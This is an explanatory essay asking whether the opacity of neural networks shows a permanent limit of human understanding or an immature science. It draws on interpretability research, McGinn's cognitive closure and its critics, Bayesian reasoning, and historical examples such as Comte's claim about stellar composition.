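# Whether the Opacity of Neural Networks Shows a Limit of Human Understanding or an Immature Science

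## What is opaque about a neural network whose every number can be read?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose the layout of the calculation but not the numbers in it. An automatic procedure called training adjusts those numbers until the program's outputs fit many examples. These networks recognise faces, predict the shapes of proteins and run chatbots. Their builders can read every number but cannot fully explain how the numbers produce the outputs.

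People draw opposite conclusions from that failure. Some take it as an early sign that humans will never be able to understand such systems, perhaps because of what the philosopher Colin McGinn calls cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to something when it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Others see the failure as normal for an immature science, and think humans can find the explanation but still lack the necessary concepts or tools, or have not yet put in enough effort. Either conclusion depends on what there is to explain in a network and what would count as explaining it.

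### From one neuron to a trillion parameters

The unit of a network is the neuron, which despite its name is a small mathematical function. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define it in two steps. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias. It then passes the sum through an activation function, which acts as a kind of threshold. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero, so that a neuron with three inputs computes

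y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b).

A neuron with inputs of 2, 3 and 1, weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 1.5, and a bias of −0.3 computes the sum 1.0 − 1.2 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.0. Its output, called its activation, is also 1.0. If the third input drops to zero, the sum falls to −0.5 and the activation is zero. The weights and biases, which are the network's parameters, stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input.

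Training sets the parameters by small corrections. Suppose the right output for the inputs above was 1.5. A loss function measures the error as a single number, often the square of the difference, which here is 0.25. The usual method, gradient descent, uses calculus to find which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. Here, every weight should rise in proportion to its input. One small step changes the weights to 0.52, −0.37 and 1.51 and the bias to −0.29, which raises the output to 1.15 and reduces the loss to about 0.12. Training a real network repeats this many thousands of times, adjusting all the parameters at once on one small batch of examples after another. A language model is trained on passages of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, without engineers writing in rules of French grammar or a method for long division.

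Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer of 1,000 neurons that each take 1,000 inputs has a million weights. A model with a trillion parameters has a million times as many, and a person reading one every second without sleep would need about 31,700 years to read them all. Large language models also contain some operations that a single neuron lacks, such as attention, which uses information from earlier words to process the current one. These operations are also explicit arithmetic, and a computer can record every intermediate result.

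The developers of such a model know its architecture (the layout of layers and connections), the rule that trained it, the value of every weight, and every activation for any input they try. They do not know why these weights yield a program that can translate a contract or find a bug in code, or when that program will fail. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) objects to any talk of mystery, on the grounds that people designed and built these systems and so know their mechanism and purpose. People do know the architecture and the arithmetic, but it is less clear that they know whatever method for translating contracts training has left in the weights.

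Some facts about a network can be read directly from its weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pasted the weights of networks trained on four Atari 2600 games into prompts for Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked which game each network played. The networks took the console's memory as input and chose among 18 joystick actions. Claude identified Pong and Freeway in five out of five attempts each and Breakout in four out of five, but failed on the fourth game. Every correct answer combined evidence about which actions the final layer separated and which few bytes of memory had unusually large weights. For Pong and Breakout, Claude matched those bytes to memory addresses it remembered. The weights were therefore enough to identify the game for some of the networks, at least for a reader who already knew the console, but identifying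 the game does not explain how a network plays it.

### Two kinds of opacity

Opacity here means that someone can see all of a system's parts and still cannot say why it does what it does. It differs from secrecy, because a network whose weights a company had kept secret would still be opaque after the company published them.

In 2023 the philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguished two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot tell, by inspecting it, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data produced its parameters. A doctor can likewise defend a diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a patch on the scan or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms.

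Søgaard then asked which properties of deep networks (networks with many layers) are enough to cause either kind of opacity. Other writers had blamed five:

- size, the sheer number of parameters;
- continuity, since the values inside are decimals and not discrete symbols;
- nonlinearity, which the activation functions introduce;
- instrumentality, meaning that the inner values have no assigned meaning;
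- incrementality, meaning that training proceeds batch by batch, in some order.

His test was to add one of the properties to a model that everyone finds transparent and see whether the model became opaque. He used two such models, a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier. The tree is a set of nested if-else rules. The classifier stores, for example, how often each word appears in positive and in negative film reviews, and combines those frequencies as if the words were independent.

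Size can make a model opaque even when each part is simple. No reader can follow a decision tree with a million nested rules, although each rule is as plain as it would be in a small tree. Size also makes it laborious to check whether two networks are the same, because ten neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes. Continuity, nonlinearity and instrumentality don't explain the opacity, because each also occurs in things people understand. Naive Bayes runs on probabilities, which are continuous, and people follow it without trouble. Decision trees are nonlinear, and the most common activation function works much like a tax that starts above a threshold. People also handle compound quantities all the time, as when they treat volume multiplied by density as mass.

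Incrementality produces training-opacity, but size does not. A network with only two parameters may have been corrected thousands of times, with each correction depending on the ones before it, so the same examples in a different order could have produced different values. (Søgaard exempts incremental methods that guarantee the same result in any order.) In a naive Bayes model, by contrast, each parameter is a frequency that someone could calculate from the data, even if there are a billion of them. Of the five candidates, then, only size is sufficient for inference-opacity, and only incrementality is sufficient for training-opacity.

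One could object that deep networks combine all these properties, and that testing each property separately misses their combined effect. Søgaard answers that other learning methods are also large, instrumental and incremental, and that small versions of them remain easy to follow. He had found no small inference-opaque model in the literature and proposed, as a bold hypothesis, that none exists, though he granted that he had no proof that size is the only source of opacity. His definitions also make it easy for a network to count as opaque. They concern what experts can say "upon inspection", so a network can be inference-opaque today and still be understood after ten years of experiments.

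Stein and Raidl's term "learning opacity" covers any poorly understood behaviour of the weights during training, not only the path from data to parameters. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later and rather suddenly, starts to get new examples right. They point out that researchers have full access to the training process and still find such behaviour surprising, so a lack of access cannot fully explain the opacity.

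Perhaps no single definition of opacity will do. Beisbart (2026) says the difficulty arises partly because researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Similarly, a reader without the concept of temperature would learn little from a complete list of the position and speed of every molecule in a gas. In Beisbart's account, "opacity" can either be an umbrella term for all the difficulties people have with these models or be reserved for one specific problem that explains many of them. The philosophers Raleigh and Knoks also try to define opacity in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025), citing both the philosophical literature and studies of the internal workings of particular language models.

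### What "understanding a model" can mean

Suppose that a language model answers "47 + 85" with "132". Someone might claim to understand the model in at least four ways.

People can predict a neural network's outputs without any idea of what goes on inside it. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do so by running the model, and a regular user can often do so from experience.

Researchers might be able to explain why the network answered 132 when asked to add 47 and 85, by showing which activations represented the two numbers and how these led to the answer. That explanation could be correct and still not apply to the next sum.

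They might be able to explain the general ability, which means stating the method the model uses for sums in general. They could also use a good explanation of this kind to identify where the method fails, for example on thirty-digit numbers.

Or they might be able to explain the whole network: every ability it has, and how all of them share one set of weights.

The dispute over human comprehension is about a network's general abilities and the network as a whole. Both sides accept that people can predict many outputs, and explaining a handful of answers would not settle the dispute. Different obstacles could prevent people from understanding the abilities and the whole network. Under a capacity limit, a person could understand each ability but would lack the memory, time or attention to hold an explanation of the whole network. Closure would put at least one ability beyond everyone, because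 understanding it would require concepts that no human can form, and dividing the work among a thousand researchers would not help. Søgaard's result, if it holds, fits a capacity limit better, since a tree with a million rules contains no rule that is hard to understand.

### Features, circuits, superposition and faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network by finding the internal parts and steps that cause its behaviour. Much of its vocabulary builds on the idea of a feature, a pattern of internal activity that stands for something. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give examples from early work on image classifiers, where single neurons seemed to encode attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge". They also warn that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the pattern inside the model and sometimes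 for the thing it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle of a representation and what it stands for the content. What a model represents is a separate question from which patterns represent it.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. A simple one has three neurons. Let x₁ be 1 if a sentence contains an opening quotation mark and 0 if not, and let x₂ be the same for a closing mark. One neuron computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), another computes h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output neuron computes max(0, h₁ − 2h₂). The output is 0 with neither mark, 1 with only one, and 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 with both. The circuit detects an unmatched quotation mark, although none of its weights has anything to do with punctuation on its own.

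As models grew, the match between single neurons and single features broke down, and Williams and colleagues report that many researchers now suspect superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that single neurons take part in several unrelated features. For example, two neurons can hold three features. Let "cat" be the pair of activations (1, 0), "rain" the pair (−0.5, 0.87) and "French" the pair (−0.5, −0.87). These three directions are evenly spaced around a circle. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the current activations by that feature's own pair and adds the two products. When only "rain" is present, the reading for rain is about 1 and the other two readings are about −0.5, which an activation function then sets to zero. When "rain" and "French" occur together, each reads at half strength, so the scheme works best if few features are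 active at once. The first neuron takes part in all three features, so it has no single meaning.

Researchers often separate such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's internal activity with a few active features from a large dictionary. The dictionary depends partly on the experimenter's settings. Some settings give a few broad features, others split these into many narrow ones, and nobody has a principled way to choose between them. Researchers tend to treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the true set of features, but Williams and colleagues doubt that a single true set exists. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and a breakdown that helps to detect deception in a model might be useless for controlling its style. If Williams and colleagues are right, the lack of one agreed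 breakdown is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, but it is also harder to say what a complete explanation of a whole network would be.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network really computes. An explanation can look plausible to people without being faithful. For example, someone might say that the quotation-mark circuit subtracts one input from the other and ignores the sign. This simple explanation gives the right answer in every ordinary case, where each input is 0 or 1. But it is false, because the subtraction gives 0 and the circuit gives 1 when both inputs are 0.5.

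Søgaard expects that a shorter account of a large network must leave more out, as a shorter summary of a novel does. The philosopher Zerilli observes that much work on explainable AI has settled for explanations that people can follow but that are less complete and sometimes less realistic, and he defends this as broadly the right approach. It may well be right for someone who wants to contest a refused loan. But it does little to settle whether humans can comprehend these networks, since a person can follow such an explanation perfectly and still be wrong about what the network does.

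## What is cognitive closure, and could a neural network fall under it?

The idea of cognitive closure comes from a debate about consciousness. McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) argued that humans will never explain how the brain produces conscious experience, although a natural explanation exists. He defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or theory.

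On this definition, closure applies to a type of mind rather than to an individual, so if a species is closed to something, even a genius of that species could not understand it. Closure also varies between types of mind, since a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot. Something can exist even if a type of mind is closed to it, just as electrons exist even though no monkey can think about them.

McGinn illustrates the definition with an imaginary creature that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. He calls its mind Humean, after David Hume, who thought human minds work this way. The creature could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, but it could never explain why, because the explanation involves molecules, which it cannot perceive and so cannot conceive of. It might still sense that something needed explaining.

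### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn thinks humans are in the Humean creature's position with regard to their own consciousness. He first claims that the brain has some natural property, P, that accounts for consciousness. Brain states cause conscious states, and he rules out miracles, so something about the brain must be responsible, just as something about organised matter must account for life. People could look for P by examining either consciousness or the brain.

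We examine consciousness through introspection. A person with toothache knows the pain directly, but however closely they attend to it, they can't discover how it depends on nerve cells. Analysing the concept of pain won't reveal this either, just as reflecting on the concept of life couldn't show how living things arise from matter.

McGinn also argues that people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves, so they cannot conceive of what echolocation is like for a bat. A theory of how a bat's brain produces that experience would have to refer to the experience, and anyone who understood the theory would understand the experience too. He concludes that humans cannot understand such a theory, and therefore cannot understand a general theory of consciousness either.

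McGinn asks readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would make its link to consciousness understandable. He thinks they will fail because the senses represent things in space, with shapes and positions, and no arrangement of such things could explain a feeling.

Science often goes beyond what people can perceive, so McGinn must also show that inference from perception cannot reach P, the property that explains consciousness. He suggests that people arrive at the concept of a molecule by thinking of smaller objects of the same general kind as the ones they see. Even if scientists form concepts more freely than this, they introduce new ones to explain their data. The data about a brain are physical, and physical concepts are enough to explain them, so someone who starts from those data will never have a reason to introduce consciousness or P. McGinn concludes that people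 cannot reach P through introspection, perception or inference from perception.

McGinn's argument depends heavily on this last step, which is open to doubt. He considers each route separately, but researchers can combine brain recordings with people's reports of their experiences, and a theory might need both. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn relies on a naive empiricism about concepts. McGinn says that humans are not Humean minds, yet he ties their scientific concepts closely to what they perceive.

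Two further points in the 1989 paper bear directly on neural networks. First, closure as McGinn describes it does not depend on complexity. He suspects that consciousness is a rather simple biological fact, since it arose early in evolution and is found throughout the animal kingdom. Second, he denies that a large increase in general intelligence would help, because descendants with much bigger brains would face the same limit if they still formed their empirical concepts from perception and introspection.

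Mathematical concepts are an exception to the constraints in McGinn's argument, because they do not seem to come from perception or introspection. He uses this exception to imagine a mind that thinks about brains and feelings the way people think about numbers, and that might find the problem easy. If such a mind is possible, the problem is only relatively closed, meaning closed to some types of mind. The closure is absolute if no possible mind could solve the problem, and McGinn leaves open which kind applies.

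### Problems, mysteries and bounded minds

Similar ideas predate McGinn. Arias Domínguez cites the physicist John Tyndall, who said in 1868 that people lack even the rudiments of an intellectual organ for reasoning from the physics of the brain to consciousness. McGinn himself drew on the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which systematically elude them. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis report in *The end of science?* (2020) that he attributes scientific inquiry to a "science forming faculty", a set of mental capacities that makes some theories available to humans and puts others out of reach. He regards the existence of such limits as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. He has also suggested that the faculties that make people good at some intellectual tasks may make them bad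 at others.

Fodor calls cognitive closure "epistemic boundedness". He argues that every finite cognitive system has some built-in structure, which restricts the kinds of representation it can process, so there are bound to be thoughts that humans are not equipped to think. This argument does not depend on evolution, and Fodor dismisses the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent. By the same reasoning, there would also be thoughts that an artificial mind could not think.

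If Chomsky and Fodor are right, humans are cognitively closed to something, but neither of their arguments identifies what. Someone could accept both and still expect a complete theory of language models within ten years. To claim that humans are closed to a particular subject, one needs a reason specific to that subject, which McGinn tried to give for consciousness.

### The argument from animals

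Much of the appeal of closure comes from a comparison with animals. A dog will never understand prime numbers, however much it is trained. Human brains also evolved, so there may be truths that humans are just as unable to understand. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection does not favour abilities that don't help organisms reproduce, and human ancestors did not need to understand the universe at large to have children.

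The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel reply that the comparison with dogs fails because humans, unlike dogs, can formulate the questions. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) recounts Kriegel's example that rats don't understand trigonometry but aren't puzzled by it either. Kriegel holds that understanding a question requires knowing what would count as an answer. A person who understands "What is John's weight?" may not know the weight, but knows that "150 pounds" is a possible answer and "yes" is not. If Kriegel is right, anyone who fully understands a problem can conceive of its solution.

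Dennett's version relies on language. He borrows the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. One of its volumes must contain the best account of consciousness possible in under five hundred pages of short English sentences. Dennett asks why people who can in principle understand all the sentences could not understand the book.

Demircioglu defends the comparison in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (*Minds and Machines*, 2016). He reads it as a modest argument, like the philosopher Thomas Reid's inference that there might be life on other planets because they resemble the Earth in some ways. It is meant to make the possibility of human closure plausible, not to prove that any particular thing is beyond human understanding.

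Demircioglu then separates two ways in which an animal can be closed to a property. In linguistic closure, the animal cannot grasp the property because it cannot understand questions about it. In non-linguistic closure, the ability to understand questions is irrelevant. Dennett and Kriegel's reply works at most against comparisons that rest on linguistic closure. Bevandić takes an example of non-linguistic closure from *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, Demircioglu's separate reply to Kriegel. A colour-blind animal has no access to redness, but not because it fails to understand questions about red. Humans may likewise lack access to some properties, however well they can ask about them.

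The same reply disputes Kriegel's account of questions. A child can understand "Where is it?" without understanding every possible answer, some of which might involve the theory of relativity. Someone who can count only to ten can understand a question about John's weight. Demircioglu also grants in the *Minds and Machines* paper that humans can ask about any property, because a thin description is enough. "What is the property that physicists call space-time?" is a question about space-time, even when someone who knows no physics asks it.

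Demircioglu has the better of this exchange, I think it fair to say, only on the narrow point.

Being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to answer it. But the comparison with animals shows only that some things might be beyond human understanding, and it gives no reason to think that neural networks, or anything else, are among them. In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn suggests that there may even be questions humans cannot ask. This matters little for neural networks, because people already ask how a language model adds, and they know roughly what would count as an answer.

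Dennett's argument also depends on the explanation fitting within five hundred pages. An explanation of a large network might run to millions of pages, even if every sentence were in short, clear English.

### Representing and imagining

"Understand" can mean two things in this debate, which Boudry and colleagues call representational access and imaginative understanding. People have representational access to some part of the world when they can develop an accurate scientific theory of it. They have imaginative understanding when they intuitively grasp what the theory describes. People can have the first without the second.

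Their simplest example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. It has 16 corners, and four edges meet at each one. Every edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. Anyone can follow that calculation, but probably no one can picture the shape as they picture a cube.

Quantum mechanics is the standard case. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes. The theory assigns each route a number called an amplitude, and the probability of arrival is the square of the total. (Amplitudes are generally complex numbers, in which case the probability is the square of the total's magnitude.) Suppose one route has an amplitude of 0.5 and the other −0.5. If an experimenter blocks either route, the particle arrives a quarter of the time, since 0.5² and (−0.5)² are both 0.25. If both routes are open, the amplitudes add to zero and the particle never arrives.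 Physicists can state this rule and use it to make extremely accurate predictions, but they have no everyday picture of how opening a second route could stop a particle from arriving.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) accuse McGinn of confusing the two kinds of understanding. McGinn claims that humans cannot produce the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is that the subject bewilders people. That would show at most that people could not intuitively grasp the theory if they had it. Feeling that one understands a theory doesn't show that it is true either, since people can easily grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly puts the Earth at the centre.

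The criticism is only partly fair to the 1989 paper. McGinn's argument about perception does rest on what readers fail to imagine, but his argument about inference concerns whether people could ever form the concept of P, whatever it would feel like to have it. He doubts that people would still be mystified if God gave them P, and he thinks the difficulty lies in getting the concept.

Boudry and colleagues also doubt that intuition has a fixed limit. Students of quantum mechanics begin by trusting the mathematics, but experts can often tell that a result is wrong before they calculate it. They develop this sense partly by using metaphors, such as waves, and by moving between different mathematical versions of the theory. If human understanding has a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect each advance to take more effort than the last, with no point at which progress must stop.

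They therefore argue that anyone who claims closure has to show that no combination of aids to thought, including writing, mathematics, computers and other people, will ever bring a solution closer. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that human brains, which had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, could never understand curved space-time. That prediction would have been wrong, even though human biology has changed little since then.

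### What concept could be missing?

To apply McGinn's definition to a neural network, someone would have to claim that explaining one of its abilities, such as adding numbers, requires a concept no human can form. McGinn's argument about consciousness gives little support to such a claim. It concerns the gap between nerve cells and feelings, which people know about through different faculties. A language model turns text into text entirely through arithmetic. Weights, sums and thresholds are mathematical concepts, which McGinn exempts from his constraints. If a network were conscious, his argument would apply to its consciousness, but how it adds would remain a separate question.

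McGinn's later work makes it even harder to argue that neural networks are cognitively closed to humans. In a 1993 book, he proposed that humans understand things by analysing them into basic elements that combine according to laws. He called this "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM, and argued that consciousness does not fit the pattern. Boudry and colleagues regard the proposal as speculative. But if it is right, a neural network is almost an ideal example of what human minds are suited to understand, since it consists of simple units that combine by fixed rules.

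People can understand a network's units without understanding the ability they produce together. The missing concept might describe the network at a higher level, just as temperature describes a gas as a whole. For example, researchers might find a feature in a language model that is active for ten thousand passages, including a paragraph about tides, a divorce petition and a recipe for bread. It might be clear that the model uses the feature to predict the next word, even though nobody can say what the passages have in common.

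People could write down the exact formula that determines when this feature is active and calculate its value for any new passage, so they would not be cut off from it as a dog is from prime numbers. But having the formula might not mean understanding the feature. Someone with a long list of primes but no concept of division can check whether a number is on the list without knowing why it is there. Vlerick and Boudry also hold that understanding a subject takes a coherent web of accurate representations, and a file of weights is not one.

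Closure therefore remains a coherent hypothesis about networks. It would have to apply to an organising concept that makes sense of the formula, because humans already have access to the formula itself. McGinn's particular constraints do not apply to mathematics. That does not prove that humans can form every mathematical concept, but someone who thinks they cannot form this one needs an argument other than McGinn's.

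### Four hypotheses about the unexplained feature

Vlerick and Boudry set three conditions for cognitive closure: the obstacle must lie in the knower, hold in principle, and be complete. These conditions help separate closure from three other reasons why nobody can explain the imaginary feature.

**Cognitive closure** would apply if the passages shared a real property and an explanation of it existed, but no human could form the concept. Another type of mind might find the explanation short and easy. Human students would fail however much time they had, even with a smaller network that contained the same feature. If people could explain most of the feature's activations and kept improving, that would count against this hypothesis, because their lack of access would not be complete.

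There would be a **capacity limit** if the feature depended on thousands of conditions that were each easy to understand but too numerous for anyone to keep in mind at once. The problem would be far worse for a whole model. Suppose a complete explanation described ten million features in one sentence each. At five seconds a sentence and eight hours a day, a reader would need almost five years to finish it and would have forgotten most of it by the end. The features also interact, and ten million of them form about 50 trillion pairs. Dividing the work or studying a smaller network would help with this kind of limit.

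McGinn's later *Cognitive Closure Generalized* blurs this boundary by counting short memory, limited attention and trouble with very long sentences as kinds of closure. In that broad sense, humans are closed to the contents of a large telephone directory. They would easily count as closed to large networks too, but the claim would lose most of its interest, since nobody doubts that human memory is finite.

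A **limit for any explainer** would exist if the obstacle lay in the network rather than the reader. The ten thousand passages might have nothing in common beyond accidents of the training data. A simpler case is a network that has memorised the results of a thousand tosses of a fair coin. There is almost certainly no explanation of its outputs much shorter than the list of results, so even a far more intelligent reader would not find one. Vlerick and Boudry exclude such cases from cognitive closure, just as they exclude the inability of any observer in our position to see beyond the edge of the visible universe. Mathematicians have proved some general limits of this kind.

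The **immature science** hypothesis would be true if humans could form the missing concept but had not yet done so, or if they lacked the tools or had not put in the effort. Bevandić proposes the term "conceptual closure" for lacking a concept that people could still acquire, perhaps through work on some other problem. The clearest confirmation of this hypothesis would be someone finding what the passages have in common, teaching it to others, and using it to predict correctly when the feature will be active in new text.

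More than one of these hypotheses could be true of the same model. Its memory of a random telephone number might have no explanation shorter than the number itself, researchers might work out next year how it adds numbers, and the complete list of its abilities might be too long for anyone to learn.

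## How much can a failure to explain something show that it cannot be explained?

Nobody has fully explained how any large language model works. Closure, a capacity limit and a limit for any explainer would each make that failure permanent, but an immature science would also have failed so far. The failure is therefore consistent with all four hypotheses. It can still raise the probability of some of them, provided it was more likely under some than under others.

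### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Its odds form is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the probability of a permanent limit of any kind divided by the probability that the science is only immature. The likelihood ratio is the probability of failure so far if there is a permanent limit, divided by the probability of that failure if the science is only immature.

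Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts with a 10% probability of a permanent limit, or odds of 1 to 9. A permanent limit guarantees failure. If an immature science had a 90% chance of failing by now, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The odds rise to 1 to 8.1, and the probability of a permanent limit rises to about 11%. If an immature science had only a 50% chance of failing by now, the ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 9, and the probability rises to about 18%. The probability exceeds one half only if an immature science had less than a one-in-nine chance of failing by now.

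The argument therefore depends on how much success people should have expected by now and on the probability they started with. A person who began at 50% would end at 53% in the first case and 67% in the second. The same failure does little to bring two people who started with different probabilities closer to agreement, so most of their disagreement must come from other arguments.

The longer a science fails to explain something, the stronger the evidence for a permanent limit, but how much stronger depends on how likely an immature science was to succeed. Suppose the probability of a permanent limit starts at 10%. If an immature science has a 5% chance of succeeding in any given year, it has a 60% chance of failing ten years in a row, and ten years of failure raise the probability of a permanent limit to 16%. Sixty years of failure would raise it to 71%. But if the yearly chance of success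 is 1%, sixty years of failure raise it only to 17%.

Failure is not evidence for one kind of limit over another. Suppose the initial 10% consists of 2% for closure, 5% for a capacity limit and 3% for a limit for any explainer. All three guarantee failure, so failure raises their probabilities by the same factor. When the total reaches 18%, closure rises to 3.6%, the capacity limit to 9.1% and the limit for any explainer to 5.5%. Anyone who infers closure from the fact that nobody has explained something needs further evidence that favours closure over the other two.

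### How much success should people have expected?

The effort to explain neural networks has no obvious starting date. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, a 2016 article in the science magazine Nautilus, noted that neural networks had been in practical use for over half a century. It also described a toolkit, then about a year old, that let the computer scientist Jason Yosinski watch single neurons of a deep network respond to a webcam, including one that seemed to respond to faces. Counting from the first practical networks gives more than sixty years of failure, and counting from tools like Yosinski's gives about ten. In the illustration above, with a 5% yearly chance of success, the probability that no explanation is possible is 71% on the longer count and 16% on the shorter one.

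Decades of failure to explain neural networks are evidence that they can't be explained only if people spent that time trying, and for most of those decades hardly anyone tried to work out what happens inside a network. Even after deep networks became successful, some researchers doubted that the effort was worthwhile. Zachary Lipton argued in 2015 that people working with enormous datasets could resist the urge to interpret their models and "place faith in empirical success". More recently, the personal essay *The Disappointing Power of Statistics* described mechanistic interpretability as the smaller strand of research on explainable AI and said that most institutional attention goes elsewhere. The hours people have spent looking for mechanisms would be a better measure than the number of years, but nobody has a reliable count.

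The networks have also kept growing. Yosinski said in 2016 that understanding AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, would require some understanding of its 60 million weights. A model with a trillion parameters has about 17,000 times as many. Even if researchers had fully explained AlexNet since then, people could still say that nobody understands the leading models. A field in this position can make steady progress and never catch up, so its failure to explain the newest model is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Failure to explain one unchanging network is stronger evidence, because each year's work can build on the last.

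Finally, researchers have not agreed on what would count as success. At a 2016 workshop on interpretability, each panelist defined the term differently. They seemed to agree that an interpretable model must be simple, but disagreed about what simplicity is. These differences make it hard to estimate the chance that the science would have succeeded by now.

This evidence supports only a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. A short history, modest effort and a growing target all make failure likely in an immature science, which puts the ratio closer to 1.11 than to 2. Access to every weight raises the ratio, since few young sciences have had such complete data.

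### Composition of the stars

One way to estimate how often failure is permanent is to look at what happened to earlier claims that something was unknowable. In the best-known example, the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in his 1835 *Cours de philosophie positive* that people could hope to determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars, but never their chemical composition.

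Comte reasoned from the available means of observation, not from past failure. He argued that people can only look at the stars, so they cannot answer any question about them that does not ultimately reduce to visual observation. The premise was reasonable, since nobody could fetch a sample, but he underestimated how much information light carries. When sunlight passes through a prism, the spectrum contains dark lines at particular colours. Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte’s Blunder*, points out that Joseph Fraunhofer had already published studies of these lines in the Sun and several bright stars, and that Comte had evidently not read them.

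In 1859, 24 years after Comte's claim, Gustav Kirchhoff noticed that two dark lines in the Sun's spectrum coincide with bright lines that sodium produces in the laboratory, and concluded that the Sun contains sodium. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had compared the spectra of about fifty stars with laboratory spectra. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, four of them wrongly.

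Then progress on composition stalled for about half a century. Astronomers could often tell that an element was present but not how much, because the strength of a spectral line depends on temperature and pressure as well as quantity. To separate these effects, they needed the theory of atoms and of ionisation (how atoms lose electrons in hot gas), which physicists developed mostly in the early twentieth century. In 1925, Cecilia Payne used the new ionisation theory to estimate the relative amounts of 18 elements in stars. She found, correctly, that hydrogen and helium predominate, though she doubted the result. Reliable quantitative analysis arrived about a hundred years after Comte's claim.

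An astronomer in 1910 could have pointed to forty years of failure by able people with good instruments, but the missing concepts were about to come from a different science. If explanations of neural networks also depend on a concept from another field, such as a branch of mathematics nobody has yet connected with them, a long stall would look the same to researchers whether or not it was permanent.

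### "We will not know"

In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond argued that science has two permanent limits: it will never explain what matter and force ultimately are, or how consciousness arises from matter. His motto was *ignoramus et ignorabimus* ("we do not know and will not know"). He said everyone would admit that science could not yet explain consciousness, and he set out to prove that it never could. But he thought scientists' past successes gave them reason to expect that they would solve ordinary puzzles about the physical world.

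His proof uses what he called astronomical knowledge of a system. This means knowing the positions and motions of all its parts exactly enough to calculate its state at any past or future time, as astronomers do for the planets. With such knowledge, he thought, muscle contraction, the secretions of glands and the development of an egg would become as clear as planetary motion. He argued that astronomical knowledge of a brain would also explain all its physical processes, but that it would reveal only matter in motion, which can't make it intelligible that someone feels pain.

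The evidence on the claim is mixed. Physiologists have since explained muscle contraction, which he called hopelessly obscure but expected science to explain. Physicists have discovered a great deal about matter, although he could reply that they still describe how it behaves and not what it is. Consciousness still has no agreed explanation after more than 150 years. That could be because he was right, or because consciousness is a very hard problem that someone will eventually solve.

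Confident optimism about what people can know has also been mistaken. The mathematician David Hilbert rejected the motto and declared in 1900 that mathematics contains no "ignorabimus". Three decades later, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that meets certain modest conditions contains statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within it.

Engineers already have something like what du Bois-Reymond called astronomical knowledge of a neural network, a full account of its parts and motions. He expected such knowledge to satisfy people's wish for causes completely, except in the case of consciousness. Yet it does not explain how a language model translates a contract. Either he overestimated what such knowledge would explain, or people now ask for more than he did. Either way, his argument gives no reason to expect a permanent limit for networks, since translating a contract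 is, on his account, the sort of physical process that people can understand.

### A worm with 302 neurons

People who expect the failure to last have their own example, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose hermaphrodites have 302 neurons. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes White and colleagues' 1986 map of the worm's nervous system as the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal. Forty years later, nobody can derive the worm's behaviour from that map. According to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, a 2019 review, the physical connections do not predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

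But less effort went into the problem than forty years suggests. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* pointed out in 2011 that the original map had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, the main nerve along the worm's underside. Earlier attempts to complete the map had assumed, without justification, that a few neurons could stand in for others. Emmons adds that 26 years passed before better technology, especially faster computers, made new studies of the same kind possible.

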